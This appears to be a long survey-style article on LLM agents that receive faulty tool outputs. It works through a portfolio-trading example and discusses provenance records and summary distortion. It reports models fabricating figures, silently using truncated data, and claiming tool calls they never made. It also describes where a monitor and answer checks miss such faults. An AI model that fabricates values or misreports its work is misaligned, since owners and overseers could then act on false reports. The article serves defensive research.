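Zhu and colleagues note the same gap in their test. Two other studies did include working tools and found only small losses in accuracy. Chandradevan and colleagues added a rule to the prompt that the model must answer "unknown" when it lacks supporting evidence. Across five models and two sets of answerable questions, accuracy fell in only one of the ten comparisons, by 2 points. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026), models were allowed to answer that a count could not be determined, and accuracy on tasks without faults fell from 86.3% to 83.5%. Neither study used the status line or share prices, so a developer would still have to run the agent on a sample of good payloads and count the false alarms.

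### Wrong figures after a successful call

A status line can be correct while the number below it is wrong. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models with tools that return values chosen to conflict with what the models probably remember. For example, a quote tool might return $247.83 for a share priced at about $180 in the training data, and the model should report $247.83.

Models rarely added invented content, doing so in 0.13% to 2.42% of the tasks that required a tool. This is consistent with Sethi and colleagues' finding that models fabricate mainly when values are missing, although the two studies define fabrication differently. But models sometimes called the tool and then failed to report its result. A strict automatic count put the median rate of this failure at 12.24% in finance, the highest of five fields, and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered share prices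 and valuation ratios compete with the values from the tool.

The finance figure may be too high, because the automatic count can treat a correct value in a different format as missing, and the raters agreed with each other least in finance. Still, a prompt instruction is evidently not enough to ensure that the model uses the tool's value, since the prompt included a rule in capital letters that this value takes precedence over memory. The prompt also included an instruction to report an empty or `null` result openly, but no tool in this test returned one.

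The models also failed to make a valid tool call in 11.8% to 28.5% of the tasks that required one. Sethi and colleagues had ruled this out by forcing the call. In some cases a small model, GLM-4-9B, made no call but still answered with "Per", the name of a tool and a plausible value. A model that does this could also write `retrieval_status: OK`, so the software should check its own log to confirm that the call took place.

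Dip and colleagues found that permission to abstain changed nothing when the tool returned a false value that looked normal, unless a separate check had exposed the fault.

### The status line in the 400-share portfolio

When the price is missing in the example portfolio and the other two payloads are sound, an agent with the status line in its prompt should send the owner a report something like this:

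`retrieval_status: FAILED`

"The price service returned no price this morning, so I could not check the 10% limit and placed no order. The holding is over the limit if the shares trade above about $50.22."

The report is useful even without today's share price, because the owner can look up the price elsewhere and compare it with $50.22, which the agent calculated from the two sound payloads.

A trading agent needs two changes to the instruction that Sethi and colleagues tested. Their experiment ended with the model's final answer, but here the agent may place the order before it writes the report, and a FAILED line would then come too late to prevent the sale. The operator would have to require the OK or FAILED line before any call to the order tool, and the software that forwards orders to the broker would have to refuse any order that follows a FAILED line or has no line before it. The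 agent also makes three data calls, and a single OK could cover two good payloads and a missing price, so each value needs its own line.

An old price is harder to catch. If the service returns yesterday's $48.00 with a success status, the model could reasonably write OK, since the tool did return a price and the tested instruction does not list outdated data among its examples. With the line in place, at most 6 of the 86 stale replies led to a dishonest answer, because the study found only 6 dishonest answers in total. That is encouraging, but the operator can do better by adding prices from an earlier day to the list of failures and setting a freshness limit, the greatest age at which a price may still be used. Both require a date in the payload, because a model that receives only "48.00" has no grounds for writing FAILED.

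## What happens when a tool returns partial data or answers a different question?

Unlike most of the faulty payloads described so far, a shortened list may contain no sign that it is unusable. Suppose the example portfolio has 30 holdings, but the broker's tool returns only the first 20. These consist of the 400 shares, at $48.00 each, and other assets worth $120,000. The agent would calculate that the shares make up 13.8% of the portfolio and sell 110 of them, for $5,280, to get back to 10%. The shares actually make up 9.6% of the full portfolio, so the agent should have kept them all.

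The agent has invented nothing, since every figure comes from a payload or from correct arithmetic, and it could reasonably write OK in the retrieval status line that Sethi and colleagues tested. A similar error occurs when a service ignores part of a request and answers a broader question. Two studies tested agents on these faults, one mainly with incomplete data and the other with requests that a service misinterpreted. Neither used market feeds, so the share and ticker examples are only illustrations.

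### Faults in real files and databases

Kaynar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a test environment called RetryRealistic, in which agents work with real files, databases and a small web server. They wrote 30 tasks with known answers and planned a fault in one tool call per run. They used nine kinds of fault, including a timeout, a locked database and a reply with only part of the data. Each task also had a second route to the answer, so an agent that noticed the fault could often still succeed.

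Four agents went through 2,100 runs with a planned fault. A separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the right one. It labeled the answer correct, a fabrication if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, or an honest failure if it reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. When two other models graded a sample of the runs, they agreed with each other on 94% of the labels. Fabrication here includes not only invented figures but also wrong totals that an agent correctly calculated from incomplete data.

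| Model | Fabrication (%) | Honest failure (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5 | 26.9 | 67.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 48.4 | 33.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0 | 18.1 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 | 55.2 | 18.9 |
| All four | 17.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 found the right answer about equally often, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. When Haiku missed the right answer, it stated a wrong one about half the time, compared with about a third of the time for the smallest Llama model. A developer who compared only how often the models were correct would miss this difference in fabrication, which matters a great deal if the answer triggers an order.

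The rates also varied with the kind of fault:

| Fault | Fabrication (%) | Honest failure (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3 | 22.2 | 39.5 |
| Malformed output | 16.4 | 28.1 | 55.6 |
| Permission denied | 15.3 | 78.1 | 6.6 |
| Timeout | 14.7 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Network error | 13.9 | 27.8 | 58.3 |
| Login required | 13.2 | 53.4 | 33.3 |
| Program ended with an error | 11.1 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
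| Not found | 11.1 | 30.3 | 58.6 |
| Database locked | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 |

Every agent fabricated most often when a tool returned partial data. DeepSeek-V4, for example, did so in 27.2% of those runs. The type of fault explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication, and the choice of model explained 3.8%. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault matters more than the model, but most of the variation had other causes.

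The 38.3% figure probably understates the risk. Of the 324 runs with this fault, 17 never reached the faulty call, and in 84 others the fault changed nothing, for example because the reply had only one row. If all the fabrications occurred in the remaining 223 runs, the rate there was about 56%.

### Silent ingestion

In one run, a truncated read returned half the rows of a revenue table. The agent added those rows correctly but reported the result as "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The right total for the full table was $48,750.

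In what Kaynar and colleagues call *silent ingestion*, an agent accepts faulty data as valid on first contact, without retrying or flagging it, and builds its answer on that data. They compared this with another plausible explanation for fabrication, in which an agent keeps retrying a broken tool and finally makes something up under pressure. Among runs with a lasting fault, 7.0% ended in fabrication when the agent retried a visibly failing call three or more times, compared with 20.7% when it retried once or not at all.

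That comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. A shortened list is not a visible failure, so runs with partial data end up in the low-retry group whatever the agent does. For denied permissions and required logins, which are always visible, the fabrication rate was between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. A direct count is more convincing, since agents repeated a call at most once in 554 of the 609 runs where it had returned partial or malformed data.

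A further experiment kept the task, the tool and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when it returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. For DeepSeek-V4, the rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with the message. For the smallest Llama model, it fell only from 37% to 33%.

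Agents also found the right answer more often after the message (60.5% of runs compared with 42.0%), presumably because it prompted them to look for the second route. If a broker's server has loaded only 20 of 30 holdings, it would therefore do better to return an error than a partial list. A list clearly marked "20 of 30" might work as well, but the experiment did not test one.

Three of the four models in this study are small or old, but better models can also fail when a tool returns a wrong result. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on simulated workflows, some of them financial. Some tests included unsignalled failures, in which a tool returned a well-formed but wrong result, such as a negative number of items in stock. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of the tasks when nothing went wrong, but only 5.75% when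 one tool's first reply was wrong in this way, although calling the tool again would have fixed the problem. A prompt that warned of tool faults and suggested ways to recover raised this to 27.75%. Even with that prompt, the nine models' recovery rate was on average 37 percentage points lower for unsignalled failures than for signalled ones.

### Written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before each action. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this step, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while correct answers stayed almost the same, at 45.5%. Honest failures therefore fell from 37.1% to about 29%. Fabrication increased for every model and every fault, and with partial data it rose from 38% to 52%. Kaynar and colleagues suggest that the step lets the model write that a result looks incomplete before using it.

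Other experiments have found that reasoning can make models invent more. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked models questions that required a tool they did not have. The models should have said so, but some invented a tool and its output or misused an irrelevant one. When only an irrelevant tool was available, Qwen3-8B did this in 36.2% of cases with its reasoning mode off and 56.8% with it on. The researchers also trained two copies of another model to use tools, one with a written reasoning step and one without. When given no tool, the copy trained with reasoning hallucinated in 90.2% of cases and the other in 41.4%.

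The results may differ because reasoning helps a model examine what it has been given but also gives it more room to fill gaps. *HalluWorld* (2026) offers some support. With extended reasoning, the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 misread given facts fell from 3.7% to 1.7%, but its error rate on what would happen next rose from 20.1% to 25.2%. Reasoning also doesn't seem to expose some faults. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), turning it on made none of four models, three of them from the Claude family, better at telling impossible statistics from valid ones.

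The Carnegie Mellon result is the closest match for an agent that reads account data, which is some reason to leave reasoning on. But DeepSeek-V4, a reasoning model, still fabricated information in more than a quarter of its runs with partial data.

### A program that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues also tried telling the agents to report unavailable data and never to state a value that no tool had returned. The instruction reduced the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, with the largest reductions where the tool returned an explicit error. With partial data, the rate was 40% with the instruction and 38% without it. An agent that mistakes a partial table for a complete one has no reason to report missing data.

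They had more success with a monitor, a second language model that watches the agent and works together with a checking program. Once an error has appeared, the monitor reviews each step and can send the agent a correction, for example to stop repeating a call that can't succeed. When the agent submits an answer, it goes through four checks:

1. The program picks out the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tool outputs. If none of them appears there, it rejects the answer.
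2. If the answer contains no value that it can check, the program asks the agent to restate the result.
3. If the answer is a sum, an average or a count, the program recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved, and rejects it if the results differ. It does this before the first check can reject anything, since a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
4. The monitor checks whether the agent answered the question it was asked.

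The agent can revise a rejected answer once. An earlier version only asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

| Result (% of runs) | No monitor | First three checks | All four checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 45.6 | 54.7 | 56.3 |
| Fabrication, all faults | 17.3 | 13.4 | 10.8 |
| Fabrication, partial data | 38.3 | 40.7 | 32.1 |

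The design explains the small gain on partial data. In the example with the $32,000 total, the program adds up the rows the agent retrieved and gets the same figure. The fourth check also passes, because the agent answered the question about revenue. The monitor doesn't intervene earlier either, because it responds only to errors and a truncated table doesn't produce one. In 224 of the 324 runs with partial data, the monitor never acted.

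The first check has another gap, because it rejects an answer only if *none* of the main values appears in a tool output. A report of "400 shares at $55.00" could pass because the 400 is in a tool output, even if the $55.00 isn't. A trading agent would need to check each value.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the checks, because the monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was stronger than any of the four agents and sent them advice during the task as well as checking their answers. The smallest Llama model's share of correct answers rose from 19% to 39%, and much of that gain may come from the advice. With the monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its share of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points.

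### Services that ignore part of a request

A service can also return complete data for the wrong question. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, give an example from a commercial service that searches for people by their job. They asked for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees and varied only the way they wrote the two filters:

| Job level | Company size | People found |
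|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | No filter | 160,884 |

All four replies had a success status. The service recognizes `vp` but not `vice_president`, and it returned no results for `vice_president` instead of an error. It also expects a comma in the size range. With a hyphen, it found 160,884 people, exactly as many as with no size filter, which shows that it ignored the filter. An agent might question a result of zero but accept 160,884 because it looks like a normal answer.

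Such failures depend on where the service publishes its rules. If a schema lists the permitted values for a filter, software can reject anything else, but it can't enforce a rule that appears only in a prose description. Li and colleagues made slightly wrong calls to services from 27 vendors, excluding from the count those the service interpreted correctly anyway. All 111 wrong calls produced an error when the schema contained the rule, but 44 of 61 failed without an error when only the description did.

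The platform that relayed the calls checks each one against the schema, and it returned all but one of the 111 errors. The experiment therefore shows that this check works, but not that vendors with detailed schemas handle bad requests better themselves. Many services define few rules that such a check could enforce. In 2,501 public service descriptions, only 15.2% of the 721,320 parameters had any.

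The researchers then gave twelve models ordinary requests, such as finding engineers at American companies. The department filter accepted 18 terms, but its description gave only one as an example, "executive". In all 88 scored calls, the models chose a term that the service did not accept. When a filter's description listed the permitted values, the models got it wrong in only 9 of 178 calls.

In a longer test, the models saw the reply and could call the service again before answering. Of these runs, 94 ended with an empty result. The models tried a different value in 11 of them and never found one that worked. For security staff, the accepted term was `it`, which is hard to find by trying synonyms of "security". In 41% of the 94 runs, the model wrongly told the user that no such people existed. In 12%, it invented a figure, such as "About 120,000 people work in human resources at US companies."

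Both 12% figures need careful interpretation. Li and colleagues counted a model as noticing the problem only if it tried another value, even though most answers included some caution and at least one suggested the filter might be wrong. One model produced 8 of the roughly 11 invented figures, so the average is a poor guide to how other models would behave.

### Listing the permitted values

When Li and colleagues put the accepted department terms into the schema, calls with an unaccepted term fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. The model can choose from this list of terms, and software can reject any other value. Across all the filters, 3 of 395 calls used a value outside the list.

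An accepted value can still be wrong. Every term for engineers that the researchers tried, such as `engineering` and `technical`, returned nothing. A model that has to choose from the list of accepted values may pick a related department instead and get people with the wrong jobs.

In one case from the study, a car search service described its condition filter as "used or new", although it also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned. When the researchers asked for certified pre-owned cars, all 23 calls requested used ones, and the service returned a plausible list of the wrong cars. The error disappeared when the schema listed every accepted value. An incomplete list in the description can therefore cause a different failure from a single example, and the list in the schema has to be complete.

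The failure also depends on how easy the values are to guess. One service documented no values for its language filter, yet every model used the right codes, such as `en` for English, because the codes follow a public standard. Models may guess common tickers correctly for the same reason. Codes that differ between vendors, such as BRK.B and BRK-B for the same Berkshire Hathaway shares, are riskier.

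*SilentProbe* comes from researchers affiliated with Monid, which runs the platform they used. They have an interest in the result because the platform provides the kind of schema check they recommend. They disclose this and have released a record of every call. The sample was limited to cheap services available on Monid, so the failure rates may not apply elsewhere.

Dip and colleagues found the same kind of fault in independent tests. They sent requests with a misnamed filter to 15 public research services, and 10 ignored the filter and returned the unfiltered count, which in the worst case was 691 times the right number. Six of 14 services also returned fewer records per page than requested, without reporting an error.

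None of these services provides share prices, but each fault has a possible equivalent in a brokerage account. The cases below are hypothetical:

| Fault | Market-data illustration | What the agent might report |
|---|---|---|
| A reply contains only part of the data | The broker returns 20 of 30 positions | The shares make up 13.8% of the portfolio |
| A value that the service doesn't recognize returns no rows | The agent mistypes a ticker when it looks up a holding | The owner has no shares in the company |
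| The service ignores a badly written filter | A request for today's trades has the date in the wrong format and returns trades from every day | The agent has already reached its daily trading limit |
| The model settles for the nearest listed value | A tool's description lists only opening and closing prices, and the owner asks for the after-hours price | The closing price is the after-hours price |

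In most of these cases, the number in the report is real but refers to something else, so the error is hard to catch by checking whether the number appears in the payload.

### Where the data goes missing

Data passes through several layers of software before it reaches the model, and any of them can shorten it. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for places where this happens in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. In a typical failure of the kind they describe, a service returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent then describes those 1,000 as "the records".

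Researchers examined tools for 15 biological databases and confirmed 91 failures by hand. Of these, 52 arose in the database's own API and 25 in the wrapper, the software that turns the API into a tool for the agent. Missing data or fields were the most common problem. In one case, the ClinVar database supplied a field that showed which records counted toward an overall classification, but the wrapper dropped it, so the model couldn't tell those records from the rest.

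The 91 failures came from 198 test cases that a language model had designed around suspected faults, so they don't measure how often such tools fail. The researchers also observed, without giving a count, that the agent usually reported explicit failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that a list might be truncated.

For a trading agent, the audit suggests comparing the broker's original reply with the text the model receives, since a field such as "more results available" could be lost before it reaches the model. Waiting for someone to notice a strange report is a poor substitute for this check. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) cites a system in which an agent mistook a stored error page for content and wrote a confident analysis of it. A person reading the output was the first to catch 70% of that system's silent failures.

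### Testing the service with a second question

Software can catch some of these faults by sending the service an extra request. Dip and colleagues used a simple rule for counts. If *N* is the number of records the service reports, then for any two conditions A and B,

*N*(A and B) + *N*(A and not B) = *N*(A)

Suppose a broker's tool reports 30 American holdings, and the agent requests a count of those that are technology companies. If the tool ignores the technology filter, it will return 30. It will also return 30 for American holdings outside technology if it ignores that filter too. The two counts add up to 60 instead of 30, so the software can detect an error but can't tell what the right answer is.

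Warning a model that a count had failed a check did little good if the model could still decide whether to use it. In tests with faulty counts, seven open models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs without any check and in 70.1% when the software warned them about a failed count. Many mentioned the warning and reported the number anyway. When the software withheld the failed count and refused any answer based on an unchecked one, wrong answers fell to 1.7%. The newer GPT-5.6 models gave wrong answers in 59.0% to 89.4% of runs without the check, and in at most 1.4% with the count withheld.

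The agents avoided wrong answers mostly by not answering. Under these faults, the open models' correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, although their accuracy without faults stayed at 84.9%. On six new kinds of fault that the researchers wrote after finishing the method, the check reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. The check also misses any error that is consistent across requests. For example, if the broker's server has lost ten holdings, the counts of the other 20 will still add up.

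With live data, a total can also change between the first request and the second. This let four wrong answers through in one of the tests by Dip and colleagues, and market data changes far more often than most research databases.

Comparing the shortened list of positions with a separate figure would work better. The 20 holdings add up to $139,200. If the broker's portfolio tool reports a total of $200,000, the software can calculate that $60,800 is missing and block the sale of the 110 shares.

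## How can each number carry a record of where it came from?

In the last example, the software could detect the missing $60,800 only because it had data on what the two totals referred to, but a language model often receives only the digits. A *provenance record* is data attached to a number that shows where it came from, what it refers to, when it was true and how the agent derived it. With such records, an owner or a program can tell this morning's price from yesterday's, and either from one the model made up.

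### The fields of a record

Some of the fields describe the number's *binding*, or what it refers to. To make "48.00" usable, the record has to name the entity (the company's shares, by ticker and exchange), the quantity (the closing price) and the unit (US dollars per share). A figure from company accounts also needs a period and a scope, such as the third quarter and the whole group rather than one division. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk's ratio of 2025 earnings to a 2024 share price was a binding error because both numbers were real but came from different years.

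The record needs both the time the agent fetched the value and the time at which the value was true, because a service can deliver an old value at any moment. If the agent fetches yesterday's close at 9:31 this morning, the fetch time makes the price look fresh. A freshness limit therefore has to measure age from the time at which the price was true.

The remaining fields give the source, the kind of number, the formula and its inputs, and the checks the number passed. The source should identify the individual tool call, so anyone can find the payload in the log. The list of checks for the false $123.47 price from 2017 would have shown that nobody had compared that price with the previous close.

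Suppose today's price is missing, and the agent estimates it from yesterday's close and the industry's 1% rise. It gets the close from the broker's price-history tool and the rise from an index service. These are the records for the close, the estimated price and the percentage that the owner sees:

| Field | Yesterday's close | Today's price | Share of portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 48.00 | 48.48 | 9.7 |
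| Unit | US dollars per share | US dollars per share | Percent |
| Entity | The company's Nasdaq shares | The company's Nasdaq shares | The owner's account |
| Quantity | Closing price | Market price | Value of the 400 shares as a share of the total |
| True at | Yesterday, 4:00 pm | Today, 9:30 am | Today, 9:30 am |
| Fetched or calculated at | Today, 9:31 am | Today, 9:32 am | Today, 9:32 am |
| Source | Price-history tool, call 4 | Calculator, using calls 4 and 5 | Calculator, using calls 2 to 5 |
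| Kind | Verified input | Estimate | Estimate |
| Formula and inputs | None | Close × 1.01 | 400*p* / (400*p* + 180,800), with *p* = 48.48 |
| Checks passed | Right ticker, last trading day | Both inputs verified | List of holdings complete |

The record for the estimated price should also point to call 1, which returned no current price, as the reason for estimating.

An ordinary log of tool calls is not enough, because it doesn't separate the information that influenced a result from the information that supports it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, draws this distinction. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. If an alarming headline led the agent to check this holding, the headline belongs in the log but not among the inputs to the 9.7%.

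### How a total inherits its label

A calculated figure can be no better supported than its weakest input. Software can apply this rule by ranking verified inputs 0, computed figures 1, estimates 2 and invented figures 3. A figure *y* calculated from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ then has the rank

*r*(*y*) = max(1, *r*(*x*₁), …, *r*(*x*ₙ))

The estimated price of $48.48 therefore gives the 9.7% a rank of 2, and the invented $55.00 would give the percentage a rank of 3.

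The age and scope of the inputs also carry over to the result. A total for Monday's portfolio that uses Friday's price for one holding is partly out of date, and any figure calculated from a sum of only 20 out of 30 positions is incomplete.

The rule has a drawback in large portfolios. If one small holding rarely trades and always needs an estimated price, every total will carry the label "estimate", and the owner will learn to ignore it. The record can therefore also show how much the estimate matters. If the $48.48 could be 5% too high or too low, the portfolio's total value would change by about $970, or 0.5%, which hardly matters to most owners. But the holding's share of the portfolio would range from 9.2% to 10.1%, on both sides of the 10% limit, so the error could change the result of the trading rule.

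### Three levels of fair value

Accountants use a similar rule. Companies report many of their investments at fair value, the price they could get by selling them in an orderly transaction on the reporting date. Under the international standard, IFRS 13, and its American counterpart, ASC 820, they sort the inputs to each valuation into three levels:

| Level | Input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An unadjusted quoted price for the identical asset in an active market | The closing price of a listed share |
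| 2 | Other data that the company can observe in the market, directly or indirectly | The price of a similar bond |
| 3 | Data that the company cannot observe in the market | Its own forecast of a private firm's cash flows |

The whole valuation takes the level of its lowest-ranking significant input, with Level 3 the lowest. Counting only significant inputs addresses the drawback described above, because a trivial Level 3 input does not push the whole valuation down to Level 3. But deciding which inputs are significant requires judgment, and an operator would have to turn that judgment into a numerical threshold before software could apply it.

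Under the standards, if important news comes out after the market closes and the company adjusts the closing price to reflect it, the valuation drops below Level 1. An agent that raises yesterday's $48.00 to $48.48 is making the same sort of adjustment, so its result should no longer count as a quoted price.

The levels differ from the kinds of number in the agent's records, since they rank valuations by how much of each comes from the market. None of them covers a number produced without a method or inputs, such as an invented share price. Even at Level 3, a company has to disclose its valuation technique and the significant inputs it could not observe.

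### An official estimate for a missing month

The US consumer price index for October 2025 shows how an institution can fill a gap in its data without hiding it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the index, suspended most of its work during the government shutdown of 1 October to 12 November. It canceled the October report on 21 November, according to Bloomberg's *BLS Axes October CPI Report, Sets Dec. 18 for November Data* (2025). The bureau's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* confirms that the agency could not collect the month's survey data and issued no October release. The bureau later published October values only for a few component indexes that rely on other data.

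The bureau's tables show a dash for each missing value, with the footnote "Data unavailable due to the 2025 lapse in appropriations." Its public API returns the same dash and footnote. An agent could easily calculate with a zero, but a dash is hard to mistake for a number.

The US Treasury needed a number anyway, because it adjusts the principal of its inflation-protected bonds in line with the index. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) already contained a fallback for any month whose index is still missing at the end of the following month. Tipswatch's *Synthetic calculation results in 0.25% inflation for October* (2025) quoted the same wording when the Treasury used the rule. For a missing month *M*, the formula is

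CPI(*M*) = CPI(*M* − 1) × [CPI(*M* − 1) / CPI(*M* − 13)]^(1/12)

It converts the last known twelve-month rise into an equal monthly rate and adds one more month at that rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2025), the release for September, gives an index of 324.800 for that month and 315.301 for September 2024. For October, therefore:

- 324.800 / 315.301 = 1.0301268
- 1.0301268^(1/12) = 1.0024766
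- 324.800 × 1.0024766 = 325.604

This number appears in the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities* (2025), a press release of 26 November. The release explains why the bureau's figure is missing and names the regulation that contains the formula. It calls 325.604 an "index number" that the Treasury is announcing and does not attribute it to the bureau. Anyone can repeat the calculation using the two published values.

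The estimate then passes into other figures. Under the regulation, September's index applies to the bonds on 1 December and October's on 1 January, and the Treasury interpolates for the days between. For 16 December, this gives

324.800 + (15/31) × (325.604 − 324.800) = 325.18903

The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) Ref CPI and Index Ratios for December 2025* (2025) lists a starting index of 198.47742 for a 20-year bond from January 2006. Each $1,000 of that bond's original principal had grown to $1,638.42 by 16 December. If the October index had equaled September's, the amount would have been $1,636.46.

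The $1,638.42 is exact as the bond's adjusted principal, because the bond's terms define the principal by the Treasury's number. But if it is used to measure how far consumer prices had risen, it is partly based on an estimate, as are the values for every day from 2 December to 31 January. The record's quantity field has to specify which of these the figure represents, or the inheritance rule will attach the wrong label.

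The Treasury's formula was not the only reasonable way to fill the gap. To calculate its November index, the bureau carried most September prices forward into October, just as an agent might use yesterday's $48.00 as a labeled stand-in for today's price. The bureau acknowledges that this method can underestimate the index when prices are generally rising. The Cleveland Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, instead calculated monthly growth from the September and November values:

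*g* = (CPI(Nov) / CPI(Sep))^(1/2) − 1

Applying this rate to September's index gives the geometric mean of the two months, which the bureau later used for seasonal adjustment. But the November index was not due until 18 December, so the Treasury couldn't use this method for the daily values it needed from the start of that month. An estimate's record therefore has to include the method, since the reader can't tell from the label alone which of several possible numbers it describes.

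The bureau also said it didn't devise a better method at the last minute because it had no time to test one, and a late judgment might have looked like manipulation of the data. An operator has similar reasons to choose an agent's estimation method before a price goes missing. If the model can choose the method during a run, it could pick whichever one keeps the holding under its limit.

The Treasury's procedure is a poor model for a trading agent in one respect. The Treasury said it would keep 325.604 for its payments even if the bureau later reported an actual figure. Bondholders benefit from payments that won't be revised, but an agent should discard its $48.48 as soon as a real price arrives.

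### Should the model or the code write the label?

A model that writes both the report and the record of its sources can invent a source as easily as a price. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, tested how well models identify the sentences that support an answer. They used five collections of 500 questions, each paired with a document such as a legal contract or a research paper. They gave a model the document, the question and the answer, and asked it to list the supporting sentences. Then they asked the question again with only those sentences as context. They counted the list as verifiable provenance if the new answer was equivalent to the original.

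On average, the listed sentences failed this test in 26% of cases for GPT-4o, 35% for GPT-4o mini and 47% for Gemini 2 Flash. Lin and colleagues describe this as "roughly half", which is accurate only for Gemini. All three models are old, and newer ones may do better.

A wrong answer can also pass the test. A model that misreads a table once may misread it the same way again and so confirm its own error. It may also answer from memory, regardless of which sentences it sees.

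Lin and colleagues then built BLIP, a program that finds the supporting text without relying on the model's own list. It looks for a small part of the document that still produces the same answer, and stops when removing any further sentence would change the answer. Removing sentences one at a time took more than two hours on documents of about 9,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and cost over 100 times as much as asking the original question. BLIP's faster search costs about the same as asking the original question.

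Searching for a figure's source could help when the figure is buried in a long company filing. The search is unnecessary for a share price from a quote tool, because the code that made the call already has the payload that contained the price.

Another approach is to train the model to write better records. In *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the model attaches a record to each sentence of its answer. The record names the tool call, the piece of evidence from that call, and one of three relations between the evidence and the sentence: quotation, compression (a faithful shortening) or inference. A checker tests whether the call exists, whether the evidence comes from it and whether the stated relation holds. The record is valid only if it passes all three tests.

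During training, the model earned a reward only if its answer was correct and every record was valid. Part of the reward depended on the proportion of tool calls that the answer used, which discouraged pointless calls.

The test had 2,550 questions about images, none of them about live financial data. The first row below shows the same base model after ordinary training in tool use:

| Training | Correct answers (%) | Traceability accuracy (%) | Tool calls |
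|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use only | 70.94 | Not applicable | 4,949 |
| Examples with records | 73.56 | 77.53 | 4,034 |
| Examples, then rewards for valid records | 78.23 | 93.61 | 3,486 |

Yu and colleagues emphasize that their model beat the best commercial one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 23.8 percentage points, but Gemini had no training on this task. The gain of 7.3 points over ordinary tool training is a fairer measure of the method. Yu and colleagues attribute this gain to the records, but some of it may come from the extra round of training, which also rewarded correct answers.

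Their training data shows how unreliable model-written records can be. The model that wrote the example records was given the correct answers, but only 14,183 of 23,655 examples passed the filters. One filter removed a piece of cited evidence and ran the task again. If the answer and its record stayed the same, the example failed, because the answer apparently didn't depend on that evidence.

For a trading agent, code can write most of the record. It can take the tool call and fetch time from the log, and the ticker, unit and time at which the price was true from the request and payload, if the service returns them. The formula and inputs come from the calculator, and the kind of number comes from the ranking rule. The model chooses which figures to use and writes the sentences around them.

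A developer can enforce this division by having the model write a reference such as `{price_today}` instead of digits. The code then inserts the number and its label, and rejects any figure the model typed itself. This prevents the model from putting an invented $55.00 in a report, but it could still write "today's price is" before a correct reference to yesterday's close. The wording therefore needs a separate check.

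Code can mislabel numbers too. If a wrapper copies the fetch time into the field for when the price was true, old prices will look current. A developer can find this mistake by sending one price of known age through the system. One test is not enough for a model, which may label the same price correctly today and wrongly tomorrow. The code also has to store the records where the model can't edit them. Wang and colleagues found that few of the systems in their survey report any protection against tampering.

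### Labels lost in summaries

Even a correct label can disappear when one agent summarizes for another. Suppose the first agent writes that the holding is "about 9.7% of the portfolio, assuming that the shares moved with their industry". A second agent condenses 30 such notes into a morning brief and writes "9.7%, under the limit". A third agent, which places the orders, reads only the brief, which doesn't show that today's price was missing.

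Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured how much a summary can change an investment judgment. They collected 300 management discussions from the quarterly filings of large American companies, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts. One model shortened each text to a list of points, about 4% to 5% of its original length. Another model then read either the full text or the summary and judged the outlook for the share as negative, neutral or positive, roughly equivalent to sell, hold or buy. The table shows how often the judgment differed from the one based on the full text, averaged over two judging models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5:

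| What the judging model read | Filings: changed (%) | Earnings calls: changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| A plain summary | 31.5 | 24.9 |
| Two models' summaries merged into one | 25.6 | 21.7 |
| A summary written to preserve context | 21.2 | 22.1 |
| The better of two such summaries, checked against the source | 19.5 | 19.9 |

The first row shows how much the judgments vary by chance. Klement's commentary on the study gives higher rates of about 11% and 9%, but these are for the Gemini model alone. By either measure, plain summaries changed far more judgments than chance did.

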